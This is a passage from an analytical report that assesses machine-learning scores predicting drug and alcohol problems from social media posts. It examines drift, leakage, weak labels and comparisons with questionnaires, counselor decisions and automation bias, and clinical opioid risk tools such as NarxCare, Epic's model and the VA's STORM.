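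| Trained on | Tested on 2012–15 | Tested on 2015–18 | Tested on 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–21 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The losses are small. A model trained on posts from 2012–15 did about as well on posts from 2018–21 as a model trained on those later posts. Anyone who wants to keep using an old score could cite this table.

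Harrigian and Dredze were more worried than reassured by it. One of them also read up to 30 of the most influential tweets from each of 300 people and looked for signs of depression. In the first period, 76% of those in the depression group showed some evidence. By 2018–21 only 39% did, presumably because many had recovered. If visible depression fell by half and the AUC hardly moved, the models were probably recognizing something else about these people. The reading turned up candidates. People in the depression group tended to overshare, writing openly about sex, family fights and drugs, and a surprising number ran fan accounts for pop stars such as Harry Styles. Harrigian and Dredze warn that the models may partly be detecting people who disclose a diagnosis, as opposed to people who have one. (The reader was a computer scientist, and two others who repeated part of the work agreed with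 the first only moderately.)

A drug score could keep its AUC for years in the same way, by recognizing people who like to talk about their problems.

### How drug words and drugs have changed

Drug vocabulary probably goes out of date faster than depression vocabulary, because the drugs change. The 2019 models used posts from January 2012 to May 2018. Since then, illegally made fentanyl has replaced heroin in much of the American market, often as counterfeit oxycodone pills, and dealers have mixed it with animal sedatives such as xylazine.

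A model that relies on drug names then goes wrong in three ways. First, its list lacks new words. It would not count "tranq", a street name for xylazine, as a drug mention, so the shares of the other drugs would come out too high. Second, old words change their meaning. In 2013, "blues" in a drug forum usually meant genuine oxycodone tablets, but today it often means counterfeits containing fentanyl. Third, a word can keep referring to the same drug while the people who use the word change. The man in the 2019 case study wrote about fentanyl patches, a medical product, but someone who writes "fent" today is more likely to mean street powder or pills.

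The effect on the score could be large, because the 2019 model predicted a far better outlook for people who mainly mentioned fentanyl than for people who mainly mentioned heroin. A man who writes about fentanyl today because that is what his dealer sells may have the same habits as a man who wrote about heroin in 2015. If the model treated each man like the average for his drug, the man writing about fentanyl would look much safer, although his supply is more dangerous.

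*The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) studied estimates of depression during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that a small number of words with unstable meanings could noticeably change the estimated trend. Large language models handle new slang better but still miss some of it.

Calibration can drift even if users' language stays the same, because Reddit's growth since 2019 has brought in newcomers who may move to recovery forums at a different rate than earlier users. A builder can detect this by labeling a fresh sample each year and comparing predicted rates with actual ones. If the model still ranks users in that sample as well as before, recalibration is enough. Otherwise, the model needs new training data.

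### Leakage between training and test data

A model can also look good in testing because information about the test cases, or about their future, reached it during training. This is called leakage, and it is easy to cause by accident.

The most common form of leakage in studies of posts comes from splitting the posts at random when the claim is about people. If a woman has 40 posts, 32 might go into the training data and 8 into the test data. The program can then learn that anyone who mentions her town and her brand of cigarettes is a user in recovery, and get all 8 right without learning anything about recovery. The fix is to put all of a person's posts on one side of the split. Lu and colleagues split by user for the classifier, although someone with two accounts could still appear on both sides.

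Their other choices leave more room for leakage. The feature selection may have included test users, and they also compared five sets of inputs on the same 88 people and reported the best. If five models each had a true accuracy of 70% and were each tested on a different group of 88 people, the best of the five would average about 76% by luck alone. The five versions in the 2019 study share inputs and test users, so their chance errors would be similar and the boost smaller, but some of the gain from 69.3% to 75.0% could come from this. A builder can avoid the problem by choosing the inputs with cross-validation on the training users and using the test set only once.

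The survival model raises a similar doubt. Lu and colleagues applied it to the 440 users from the classifier to get the average chances for each drug. They had trained it on 1,775 people from the same forums, and some of the 440 were probably among them. A model nearly always fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones, so the separation they show between movers and stayers may overstate how well the model works on new users. The case study may have the same problem.

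Stricter testing can remove most of a model's apparent skill. In *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018) tested leading methods for tracking people's mental health from their phones and posts, using them as a real service would have to. The methods could "barely outperform the most naïve baselines". Such a baseline might be a guess that a person feels today the way they usually feel. Language models are much better now, but a better model exploits leaked information at least as well as a weak one.

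The cleanest way to test a predictive score is on people from a later period than the training data. For example, the builder could train the model on people whose outcomes were known by the end of 2024, then use it unchanged to score people who first posted in 2025.

### When a rough ranking is enough

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that outreach doesn't need exact probabilities. A service with limited staff only needs to know whom to contact first, and it can decide that from the order of the scores even if they are poorly calibrated.

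Suppose an outreach team can write to 50 of the 1,000 users. If it picks them at random, it reaches about 4 movers. If it picks them at random from the 286 flagged users, it reaches about 9, and the other 41 or so get a message they didn't need. Choosing the users with the highest scores would probably reach more movers.

For this to work, the message must be harmless to those 41 people. A note to everyone who posts about opioids, saying where to get naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), would probably be harmless. A letter telling someone that an algorithm considers them a likely addict would not be, and neither would a flag in a client's file. The offer should also match the label. People who are about to post in a recovery forum may welcome an invitation to a support group, but they are not necessarily the people most likely to overdose. Finally, the score has to rank the people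 the team contacts correctly, since recalibration cannot fix the ranking. If the team used the forum grades from the 2024 study, it would contact cannabis users before heroin users.

The case for a score is also weaker when outreach is easy. If a message takes almost no time or money and harms nobody, the team should send it to all 1,000 people and reach all 72 movers. In the net benefit table, contacting everyone is the best option for anyone who would act at a 2% risk. A notice pinned to the top of a forum also reaches people without anyone's history being read. The ranking is useful when each contact takes substantial staff time, there are far more people than the staff can reach, and a mistaken contact does little damage, as when a small outreach team faces several thousand forum members. A counselor with thirty clients doesn't need the ranking because she can ask all of them.

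## Comparing the score with clinical assessment

A score has to improve on asking clients about drugs. Comparing the two fairly requires a reference standard, the best available measure of the outcome, which for a substance use disorder is a clinical interview. Clinicians also test blood, urine and hair, but these tests cannot replace the interview because, according to *Differentiating Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Using Multiclass Machine Learning Models* (2026), psychiatry has no validated biomarker for these disorders.

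The studies below come closer to a clinical assessment than the forum studies do, because the researchers recruited people who agreed to share their accounts and compared each person's posts with that person's answers, medical records or progress in treatment. None of them checked posts against an interview about the eleven DSM signs.

### Posts against people's own answers

*Identifying substance use risk based on deep neural networks* (Hassanpour, Tomita and colleagues, 2018) describes the Instagram study that Swailum summarizes. The researchers recruited 3,198 adults, mostly through a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person answered an adapted version of ASSIST, a standard screening questionnaire about alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The researchers excluded 911 of them because their accounts contained nothing to analyze, which left 2,287. For each person, the program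 drew a random sample of 20 images, captions and comments, turned them into lists of numbers and averaged the lists.

The AUC of 0.65 for risky drinking came from a test group of only 228 people, so its 95% range is about 0.58 to 0.72 by a standard approximation. Counting alcohol-related words in captions was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51. Images alone reached 0.54, people's own captions 0.56, and comments, which mostly come from other users, 0.60, though differences this small could be due to chance.

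The label was also weak. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Associations Between Substance Use and Instagram Participation*, Bergman, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain that "at-risk" meant having had more than a few drinks in a day at least once in the past year. Of the 3,117 people in their sample, 55% met that definition. SAMHSA estimates that only about 9% of Americans aged 12 and over have an alcohol use disorder, so most of these "at-risk" drinkers probably don't have one. If 55% of the test group met the definition, calling everyone a risky drinker would have given an F1 score of 0.71, compared with the model's 0.72.

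The model did not detect drug use reliably, but a small test can miss a real signal. In Bergman's sample, 22% had used illegal drugs in the past year, so the test group would have included about 50 such people, enough for an AUC above roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant. The posts could still contain a signal, but it would be too weak for a counselor to use.

Ding, Bickel and Pan (2017), in *Social Media-based Substance Use Prediction*, got much better results from Facebook, with AUCs of 0.81 for alcohol, 0.84 for drugs and 0.86 for tobacco. Their data came from a personality-test app that collected it with users' consent between 2007 and 2012. Few people had both answered questions about drugs and shared enough of their activity, so the best models, which combined posts with Facebook "likes", were trained on only 896 labeled people. To make up for this, they first trained their programs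 on the posts and likes of many more unlabeled users.

One of their comparisons is relevant to the 2019 Reddit study by Lu and colleagues, which also turned posts into document vectors. The AUC for drug use was 0.82 when they treated everything a person had written as one document, but 0.53 when they made a vector for each post and averaged the vectors, as Lu and colleagues did. Nearly all the posts Lu and colleagues used were about drugs, so averaging probably hurt their results less, but anyone building such a score should try both methods.

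Ding and colleagues adjusted their models' settings to maximize cross-validation results and did not report a separate final test, so their figures are probably somewhat too high. Their labels measure frequency of use (never, less than weekly, or at least weekly), so someone who drinks one glass of wine every Sunday is in the top group for alcohol.

*Identifying Marijuana Use Behaviors Among Youth Experiencing Homelessness* (Deng, Urbaczewski and colleagues, 2024) has the participants most relevant to a counselor at a public clinic. The researchers recruited 133 people aged 18 to 24 at a nonprofit organization in Denver and asked them which drugs they had used in the past 30 days. Of the 130 with valid data, 46 had posted nothing on Facebook in the past year. The other 84 had written 18,788 posts.

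The best model predicted marijuana use with an AUC of 0.72 and an accuracy of 81%. Since 58 of the 84 people (69%) used marijuana, always answering "yes" would have been 69% accurate. The model classified about ten more people correctly than that rule would have. Another model, built on survey data such as demographics and criminal history, also had an AUC of 0.72.

Deng and colleagues worried most about false alarms, because people often assume that homeless youths use drugs. They report false-positive rates of 10% for men and 23% for women, but these seem to be shares of everyone tested. The usual false-positive rate is the share of non-users who are wrongly flagged, which can be calculated from the other results. With a sensitivity of 95%, the model flagged about 55 of the 58 marijuana users. With a positive predictive value of 81%, it flagged about 68 people in all, so it wrongly flagged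 about 13 of the 26 non-users, or about half.

### Posts against medical records and treatment

*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) compared Facebook posts with diagnoses that clinicians had recorded. The 999 participants were patients of a Philadelphia health system who had agreed to share their medical records and posts. The records of 64 participants contained a code for drug abuse, and those of 34 contained a code for alcohol abuse. The posts predicted all 21 groups of conditions in the study better than chance, including these two.

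The words "drink", "drunk" and "bottle" predicted alcohol abuse, as one would expect, but the main marker of drug abuse was hostile language, which also marked psychosis. An angry post is therefore weak evidence of which of the two a person has, if either. The records probably missed cases as well. Only 3.4% of the patients had an alcohol code, while about 9% of the population has an alcohol use disorder. Three-quarters of the patients were women, who have lower rates than men, which may explain part of the gap.

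The most promising results from social media posts come from people already in treatment. Brenda Curtis, Salvatore Giorgi and colleagues recruited 504 patients from outpatient programs in Philadelphia. Only 269 of them had written the required 200 words on Facebook in the previous two years, according to Dartmouth College's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The patients also completed the Addiction Severity Index, a structured interview about the extent of a person's problems, and then answered weekly questions by text message.

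Giorgi and Curtis (2023), in *Leveraging AI to predict substance use disorder treatment outcomes*, used a model to predict whether each patient would be abstinent, relapse or drop out within 90 days. Its AUC was 0.725 with the posts and 0.658 with the interview. Both researchers work at the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). According to NIDA IRP's *Hot Off the Press* (2023), nearly 80% of the patients with low-risk scores stayed in treatment for 90 days, compared with 20% of those with high-risk scores.

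A score based on posts did better than a professional tool, which counts in its favor. But the interview is mainly meant to describe how severe a patient's problems are, so predicting who will leave treatment is not its strongest use. A fairer comparison would be with a questionnaire designed to predict dropout, such as the one that Sirvent-Ruiz, Miranda and Moral-Jiménez (2025) developed in *Prediction of therapeutic dropout in patients with addictions*. It covers motivation, craving, awareness of the problem and low mood. Accounts also differ on whether combining posts with the interview improves prediction. The Dartmouth center reports that the combination predicted dropout best, while Hedrih (2023), in *AI-based analysis of Facebook posts can predict addiction treatment dropout, study finds*, writes that adding the interview brought no significant improvement over posts alone.

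All of these patients already had a diagnosis, so the study does not show whether posts can reveal a disorder that nobody has noticed. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a 2026 review, takes the result as a sign that real-time language monitoring could find patients who need more support. However, the posts all dated from before treatment began, so the study did not test monitoring during treatment.

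| Study | What the posts had to predict | Recruited | Analyzed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassanpour and colleagues | More than a few drinks in a day, once in a year | 3,198 | 2,287 | 0.65 |
| Ding and colleagues | How often people used each substance | 13,557 | 896 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Deng and colleagues | Marijuana use in the past 30 days | 133 | 84 | 0.72 |
| Giorgi and Curtis | Abstinence, relapse or dropout by day 90 | 504 | 269 | 0.725 |

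### What "staying in treatment" meant

In *Linguistic predictors from Facebook postings of substance use disorder treatment retention*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) looked for the words that distinguished patients who stayed in treatment from those who left. They first repeated the earlier study's method with 206 patients and got an AUC of 0.73, compared with the 0.79 they give for that study. The 206 patients came from the same data set, so this is not an outside replication.

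Liu and colleagues did not have the programs' attendance records, so they counted a patient as staying if he or she answered at least one weekly survey after day 90, and as leaving if the last answer came earlier. By that rule, 79 stayed and 127 left. They chose 90 days because it is about the median time to complete such a program, so about half of those who finish do so sooner. Someone who finished on day 80 and then stopped answering the surveys would count as having left. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that answering surveys is a proxy for staying, but they think it is a close one because staff tried to contact patients who stopped answering.

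Patients who stayed had written more about religion, family and positive feelings and had used "I" more often. Those who left had written more about the past and about more varied subjects, such as shopping, pets and the news. Liu and colleagues suggest that faith protects people by giving them purpose and self-control.

The two groups also differed in race and age. Among patients who stayed, 75% were Black and the average age was 35.6, compared with 54% and 31.0 among those who left. These differences alone could account for much of the model's success. A model that used only whether a patient was Black would have an AUC of about 0.60. One that used only age would have an AUC of about 0.64, assuming that ages in both groups follow a bell curve. Facebook posts reveal a good deal about both race and age, so part of the 0.73 may come from the model identifying older Black patients by how they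 write.

Liu and colleagues found that the links with religious, positive, present-focused and past-focused language remained significant after they controlled for gender or race, so religious wording is unlikely to be only a marker of race. However, they mention no adjustment for age, and they did not compare their AUC of 0.73 with that of a model using only age, race and gender. Merchant and colleagues made that kind of comparison for 21 medical conditions, and adding posts improved the predictions for 18 of them.

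Religious wording could also reflect something local, such as belonging to a church whose members drive patients to appointments. It would then predict less in a city where few patients belong to such a church. Merchant and colleagues found that the quarter of patients who used words such as "god", "family" and "pray" most were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used them least. So similar words went with a good outcome in one group of Philadelphia patients and with a disease in another. A program that rates a client as higher risk because she doesn't write about God may be measuring her background.

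### Asking instead

Most of the researchers who tested scores from posts treated questionnaire answers as correct. A score can at best match those answers, and it usually makes more errors and takes more work to produce. The marijuana label in the Denver study came from a single survey question that takes a few seconds to answer.

Screening questionnaires can be very short. AUDIT-C, which *My friends, I’m #SOTALLYTOBER* used with college students, has three multiple-choice questions about how often a person drinks, how much, and how often they drink heavily. Like a score, a questionnaire has a sensitivity and a specificity, and both depend on the cut-off and on how honestly people answer. But a clinic can give a questionnaire to everyone, which matters more than a modest difference in accuracy.

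Suppose 20 of 100 clients have a disorder and 10 of the 100 have written anything on Reddit, the high end of the earlier estimate for low-income clients. If clients with a disorder post as often as the others, a flawless score would find 2 of the 20, while a poor questionnaire that missed half of all cases would find 10. Facebook would cover more clients. If 53% of clients had enough text, as in the Philadelphia study, a flawless score would find about 11 of the 20, and a score with a sensitivity of 75% would find about 8.

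Researchers have also tried questioning patients much more often. Recovery Research Institute's *Artificial intelligence and smartphones for predicting opioid use outcomes* describes a study of 62 patients in California who were taking buprenorphine for opioid use disorder. For 12 weeks, an app asked them three times a day about mood, craving, pain, sleep, stress, company and drug use. A model then used seven days of answers to predict outcomes for the next day.

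The best AUC was 0.97 for predicting opioid use the next day and 0.89 for predicting whether patients stayed in treatment, based on prescription records. The 0.97 came from answers about drugs taken in the past hour, and recent use would be expected to predict further use. For next-day use, the AUC reached 0.91 with answers about mood and 0.90 with answers about where patients were and with whom. Whether patients would report missing their medication was much harder to predict, with a best AUC of 0.68.

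These figures are far higher than any from posts, but the researchers counted every missed report about opioids as opioid use, which may have raised them. *Patient Engagement in a Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that patients answered 70% of the prompts overall, with the rate falling from 83% at the start to 56% at the end. A person who has stopped answering will probably not answer the next day either, so part of the model's AUC could come from predicting missed reports. The result also needs testing elsewhere, because the study had only 62 patients from one health system.

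Even when people write in answer to a prompt, their wording is only weakly related to problem drinking. *Language-based EMA assessments help understand problematic alcohol consumption* compared participants' descriptions of how they felt with how much they drank. The strongest correlations were about 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Writing about dinner with friends was associated with drinking more, but not with a higher score on AUDIT, the longer questionnaire about problem drinking from which AUDIT-C comes. Writing about hangovers and urges to drink was associated with a higher AUDIT score, and in some cases with drinking more as well. A program trained to detect drinking will therefore flag many sociable people who have no drinking problem.

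### What a diagnosis needs that posts lack

The man in the 2019 case study was unusually frank, so his posts are a good test of how much a clinician could learn from reading alone. His sickness after running out of heroin is clear evidence of withdrawal. In one early post, a caller told him that his drugs would not come before the next day, and in another he planned to buy more while at work, so he may be spending a lot of time getting the drug. That makes one of the eleven signs definite and a second likely, and two would be enough for a mild disorder.

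The posts give little or no information about most of the other signs. A clinician would ask whether he takes more than he means to, whether his work has suffered, what he has given up and whether there is trouble at home. He doesn't mention his wife and son until his recovery-forum post, where he also says he is finding it hard to stop. His answers to the clinician might bring the count to three, which is a mild disorder, or to nine, which is a severe one and would be treated differently.

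A clinician who hasn't asked about something knows that the answer is missing, whereas a program that counts words records a zero. If a client never writes about marital quarrels, the zero could mean that he and his wife get on well, that he isn't married, or that he prefers to write about music. Training on posts alone, however many there are, won't enable the program to distinguish between these cases.

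Dates are also a problem because the signs must occur within the same twelve months, and the date on a post shows only when the person wrote it. "I used to shoot up before work" might refer to last month or to 2015. People also tend to post at particular moments, such as after a bad night, so a program may have data on two crises and none on the months between them.

A diagnosis also depends on why something happened. Sleeplessness and sweating, for example, can come from an anxiety disorder as well as from withdrawal. Somebody who misses work may be using drugs, looking after a sick parent or both. Clinicians separate these possibilities by asking further questions, each based on the previous answer. A large language model could list passages in a client's posts that seem to match each of the eleven signs, which might save a counselor some reading. If a developer also had it ask the client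 about what the posts leave out, it would be conducting an interview, with the posts as background.

The researchers are mostly cautious about diagnosis. Lu and colleagues and Yuan both say they are not making diagnoses, and Lu and colleagues add that they cannot explain why people move to recovery forums. Bergman and colleagues describe an AUC below 0.7 as low discrimination. Deng and colleagues, who hope that social workers will use their model, warn that young people who learn that their posts got them flagged might stop using services that could help them, and might tell others to stay away. The researchers still propose practical uses, but their cautions rule out treating the output as a diagnosis.

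### The case for posts

The strongest argument for using posts is that they already exist when an assessment begins. When Curtis and Giorgi's patients arrived for treatment, their Facebook pages held up to two years of writing. A questionnaire relies on what a person remembers and is willing to admit on one day, perhaps in front of someone who can report to a court or an employer. Hassanpour and colleagues point out that patients may have to recall many years of drug use during a single appointment. Posts written at the time don't depend on such recall. They also take no extra effort, whereas patients in the phone study answered fewer prompts as the weeks went by.

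Posts might also provide information about people whom clinics never see. Bergman and colleagues make this argument for the large majority who neither seek treatment nor think they need it. Many of these people have social media accounts. Deng and colleagues found that homeless young people move around and are hard to survey, yet 84 of them had together written thousands of posts that a social worker could learn from with permission.

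There is much less evidence for this second argument than for the first. Every participant in these studies agreed to take part, and the researchers found most of them through a paid task site, a hospital system, a treatment program or a charity. The studies therefore leave out people who avoid clinics and would refuse to share their accounts. The people with the most serious problems may also write less about them. *Social Media Usage and Development of Psychiatric Disorders in Childhood and Adolescence*, a review, cites research in which heavier drinkers seemed to post less over time than light drinkers, but also a study in which dependent drinkers' references to alcohol increased. In Bergman's Instagram sample, people aged 39 and over who misused prescription drugs posted less than others their age.

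The field lacks a study that collects posts, questionnaires and interviews from the same people. The California phone study belongs to a project that could supply part of this. The project's protocol, *The Feasibility and Utility of Harnessing Digital Health to Understand Clinical Trajectories*, describes a comparison of phone questions, phone and watch sensors, and social media as predictors of opioid use and of staying in treatment. That would show which source predicts best for patients who already have a diagnosis. To find out whether posts can reveal a disorder that a counselor has missed, researchers would need to recruit the counselor's ordinary clients, give them all a short questionnaire, and have a clinician who has seen neither the answers nor the posts interview them all. The most important result would be how many of the people with a disorder whom the questionnaire missed could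 have been found through their posts.

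## Deciding what a counselor would do with the score

Even if posts revealed some disorders that a questionnaire had missed, a client would benefit only if somebody acted differently as a result. Lu and colleagues describe "a software App for Redditors in which they input their posts" and add that it could serve as "a predictive device to help counselors and psychologists in advising their patients". They say little more about the proposal and name no advice that the score would change.

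### Four uses and the decision in each

Depending on who reads the score, the app would be one of four rather different tools.

| Use | Who sees the score | Decision it could change | Outcome worth predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The person who wrote the posts | Whether to take a questionnaire or talk to somebody | A current disorder |
| School or general counseling | A counselor who sees the client for something else | Whether to ask about drugs in depth | A current disorder the client hasn't mentioned |
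| Addiction treatment | The treatment team | Whom to call this week | Relapse or dropout |
| Outreach | A service that has never met the writer | Whom to write to first | Overdose, or readiness for help |

Letting people score their own posts is probably the least harmful use, because they supply the posts and can ignore the result. But a short questionnaire would give them a better answer within minutes, because they already know how often they drink or use drugs and whether they get sick when they stop. Rereading their posts in date order might help them more than the score, if it shows that they have repeatedly announced they were quitting.

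A general counselor who asks every new client about drugs doesn't need a score to decide whom to ask. The score could matter for a client who denies any drug use but has written about it, though by then the counselor has the posts themselves and has to work out how to raise them. A school counselor may have several hundred students and no time to interview them all, so a ranking could in principle help her choose whom to see. But most of those students are minors, and parents, teachers and sometimes the police will want to know what she finds.

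Clients in addiction treatment already have a diagnosis, so a score for "propensity for drug abuse" would give the team no new information. Relapse and dropout are worth predicting because staff can respond within days, for instance by phoning the client or reviewing a medication dose. The Facebook model that predicted dropout among patients in Philadelphia fits this use better than any model built on Reddit posts.

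Lu and colleagues hint at outreach when they write that knowing when people are likely to change forums could "help prioritize vulnerable individuals". In outreach, the person who wrote the posts hasn't asked anyone to look at them.

### One false alarm and one false reassurance

Two invented clients show what happens when the score is wrong. Maya, 19, sees a college counselor for anxiety. Her brother uses heroin, and for a year she has been asking questions in r/Opiates about withdrawal and naloxone. At the counselor's suggestion, she pastes in her posts and gets a score of 0.84.

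If the counselor shows Maya the number and asks about it, Maya can explain in two minutes, and the harm is limited to an awkward moment. If the counselor keeps the number to herself, she may steer session after session back to drugs, and Maya will notice. Denying a problem won't clear Maya, because people with drug problems often deny them.

If the counselor also writes "high risk, opioid misuse" in the file, a parent, a judge in a custody case or an employer's doctor who saw the note would get the score without the explanation. The law determines which outsiders may see it. Clients are aware of this risk, and Frimpong and Hlormenu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, list fear of judgment, legal trouble, job loss and loss of custody among the reasons patients underreport their drug use. They also cite a survey of 357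 patients in which those who felt more stigma were less willing to share such information outside the place that treated them.

Maya might then delete her account. She would lose touch with the people who taught her how to use naloxone, and the program would have no posts left to score. If the software displays the missing posts as a falling score, she will appear to be recovering.

Daniel, 41, seeks counseling for depression after a divorce. He drinks a bottle of wine a night and takes oxycodone left over from his mother's last illness. He writes about cycling on Reddit, and his risk score is 0.06. The counselor had planned to ask about alcohol and pills in the second session, but they spend the hour on the divorce, and the low score makes the question seem less urgent. Daniel doesn't bring up his drinking or the pills, and he may even take the score as proof that he is fine.

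Maya can correct the mistake about her if the counselor lets her, but nobody will correct the one about Daniel because nobody knows it happened. So a low score should never replace a question the counselor would otherwise have asked.

### Why a counselor might believe the number

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it leads to. Clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as Maya's counselor might, or they fail to act because nothing prompted them, as Daniel's counselor did.

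*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

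| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The effect also appears in mental health. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians who used a decision aid to diagnose autism were right 62.5% of the time when the aid's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They also felt somewhat more confident with the aid, and their confidence did not depend on whether the aid was right.

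The effort of overruling a score matters as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. To overrule a risk score, a counselor would have to read a year of posts and perhaps explain her decision in the file.

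None of these people were counselors with a client in the room who could answer back. The machine's advice in the mammogram study was also right most of the time, but at realistic base rates, most flags from a drug score would be wrong. A counselor who noticed this would soon ignore them all, which clinicians call alert fatigue. But she might not notice, because with thirty clients she would see only a handful of flags and would seldom learn whether they were right. A simple precaution is to have her write down her own judgment of the client's drug use before she opens the score.

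### Opioid scores in pharmacies and clinics

American prescribers and pharmacists already use risk scores based on prescriptions and medical records instead of social media posts. The best known come from NarxCare, which Bamboo Health sells. The *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* (2024) describes it as a tool for reviewing the state databases that record prescriptions of opioids and other controlled drugs. One of its scores runs from 0 to 999 and is supposed to reflect a patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose.

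By 2023, 44 of the country's 54 prescription monitoring programs reportedly used NarxCare, according to McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*. They found three public studies of NarxCare's overdose score, all with patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. In those studies, the score predicted opioid problems about as well as simple lists of warning signs. They found no study of how using the score affects patients. They also could not establish its purpose, because the marketing material described it as a way of "raising awareness" while the user guides recommended particular actions for particular ranges of the score.

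A pharmacist's main decision is whether to fill a prescription, so a false alarm can leave somebody in pain. In 2023 a policy group petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to take NarxCare off the market. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) quotes a patient advocate who said that people on long-term opioids or in acute pain kept being turned away. This is one side's testimony, and nobody has counted such refusals or shown how many the score caused. The company replied that its product makes no clinical recommendations and is exempt from regulation. The FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, as Anson recounts in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

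Bamboo Health (2021) cites a federally funded study that compared another of the company's scores with the World Health Organization's screening questionnaire and found the score effective as a first, universal screener for prescription opioid risk. *Algorithmic Opacity in Opioid Risk Scoring* reports less favorable results for a NarxCare score that researchers rebuilt from its technical specifications and ran on prescription and insurance data. Between 1% and 32% of its flags were correct, against a reported benchmark of 75%. The rebuilt score may differ from the commercial product, which outsiders cannot fully inspect.

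Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, offers a score for the risk that a patient will be diagnosed with opioid use disorder or overdose within a year. In *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. The score's AUC was 0.815, which they call excellent. But at the cut-off in use, it flagged about 2,700 people, of whom only 185 (7%) received one of these diagnoses. It missed 2,177 others who did.

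A patient with one of those flags was about 20 times as likely as the average patient to have the outcome, and some of the "false alarms" may have had an undiagnosed disorder. One correct flag in 14 could be good enough for offering naloxone, but it plainly isn't for refusing painkillers. In Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Hooker said she worried most about the missed cases and asked whether anyone had worked out, before releasing the tool, how it would improve care.

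### Flags that led to a review

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers, planned more carefully what staff would do with a risk score. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. Staff see the percentage, the reasons for it and a list of possible safety measures. In 2018 the agency ordered its hospitals to have a team from several disciplines review every patient the tool rated "very high" risk.

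The agency also tested that order in a randomized trial. At first, only the riskiest 1% of patients counted as very high risk. The agency then widened the group to the riskiest 5% at randomly chosen times across all 140 medical centers. The trial compared patients ranked between the top 1% and the top 5% before and after their center made the change, with 44,042 patients in all.

| | Before the change | After the change |
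|---|---|---|
| Team reviewed the case | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Recorded overdose, fall, accident or other serious event | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died within the follow-up of about four months | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The raw death rates are nearly the same. After the researchers adjusted for trends over time and for differences between patients and centers, the odds of death were 22% lower among patients in the wider group (95% range 6% to 35%). This is the best result any drug-risk score has produced, and it is based on deaths, which hospitals record reliably. The researchers suggest that the reviews may have uncovered more serious events, which would hide a real reduction in the middle row.

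There are reasons to doubt this result, however. The researchers added death as an outcome after the trial had begun, and the serious events they had originally set out to reduce did not change. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Lowering the odds of death by 22% would cut a 6.7% death rate to about 5.3%, or 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The order led to about 256 extra reviews per 1,000 patients, and at the average death rate about 17 of those 256 patients would have died. If the reviews alone caused the drop, they prevented about 14 of those 17 deaths. More likely, the reviewed patients were sicker than average, the "very high" label prompted other care, or chance exaggerated the benefit.

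The trial tested a requirement to review more patients, so it cannot show that STORM picks patients better than a simpler rule would. In a separate validation study, STORM found nearly twice as many patients who later had a serious event as earlier methods did, according to the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). McElfresh and colleagues note that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white.

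A hospital in Wisconsin tried a program that reads the notes in a patient's record for signs of opioid misuse. Staff who opened a flagged patient's chart saw a dismissible alert recommending a consultation with an addiction specialist and monitoring for withdrawal. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports that among patients who got a consultation, about 8% were back in the hospital within 30 days, compared with 14% in the two earlier years when staff decided on their own.

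The program hardly changed how many patients saw a specialist (1.51% of hospital stays, up from 1.35%), but it may have changed which patients did. If it brought in milder cases, readmissions in that group would fall even if no patient was better off. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* reports that readmissions across all adult patients stayed the same and that no more of them received medication for opioid use disorder. The unchanged overall rate is weak evidence against the program, since the estimated reduction of 16 readmissions in roughly 17,600 stays is too small to noticeably change that rate.

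### Alerts during treatment and inside recovery forums

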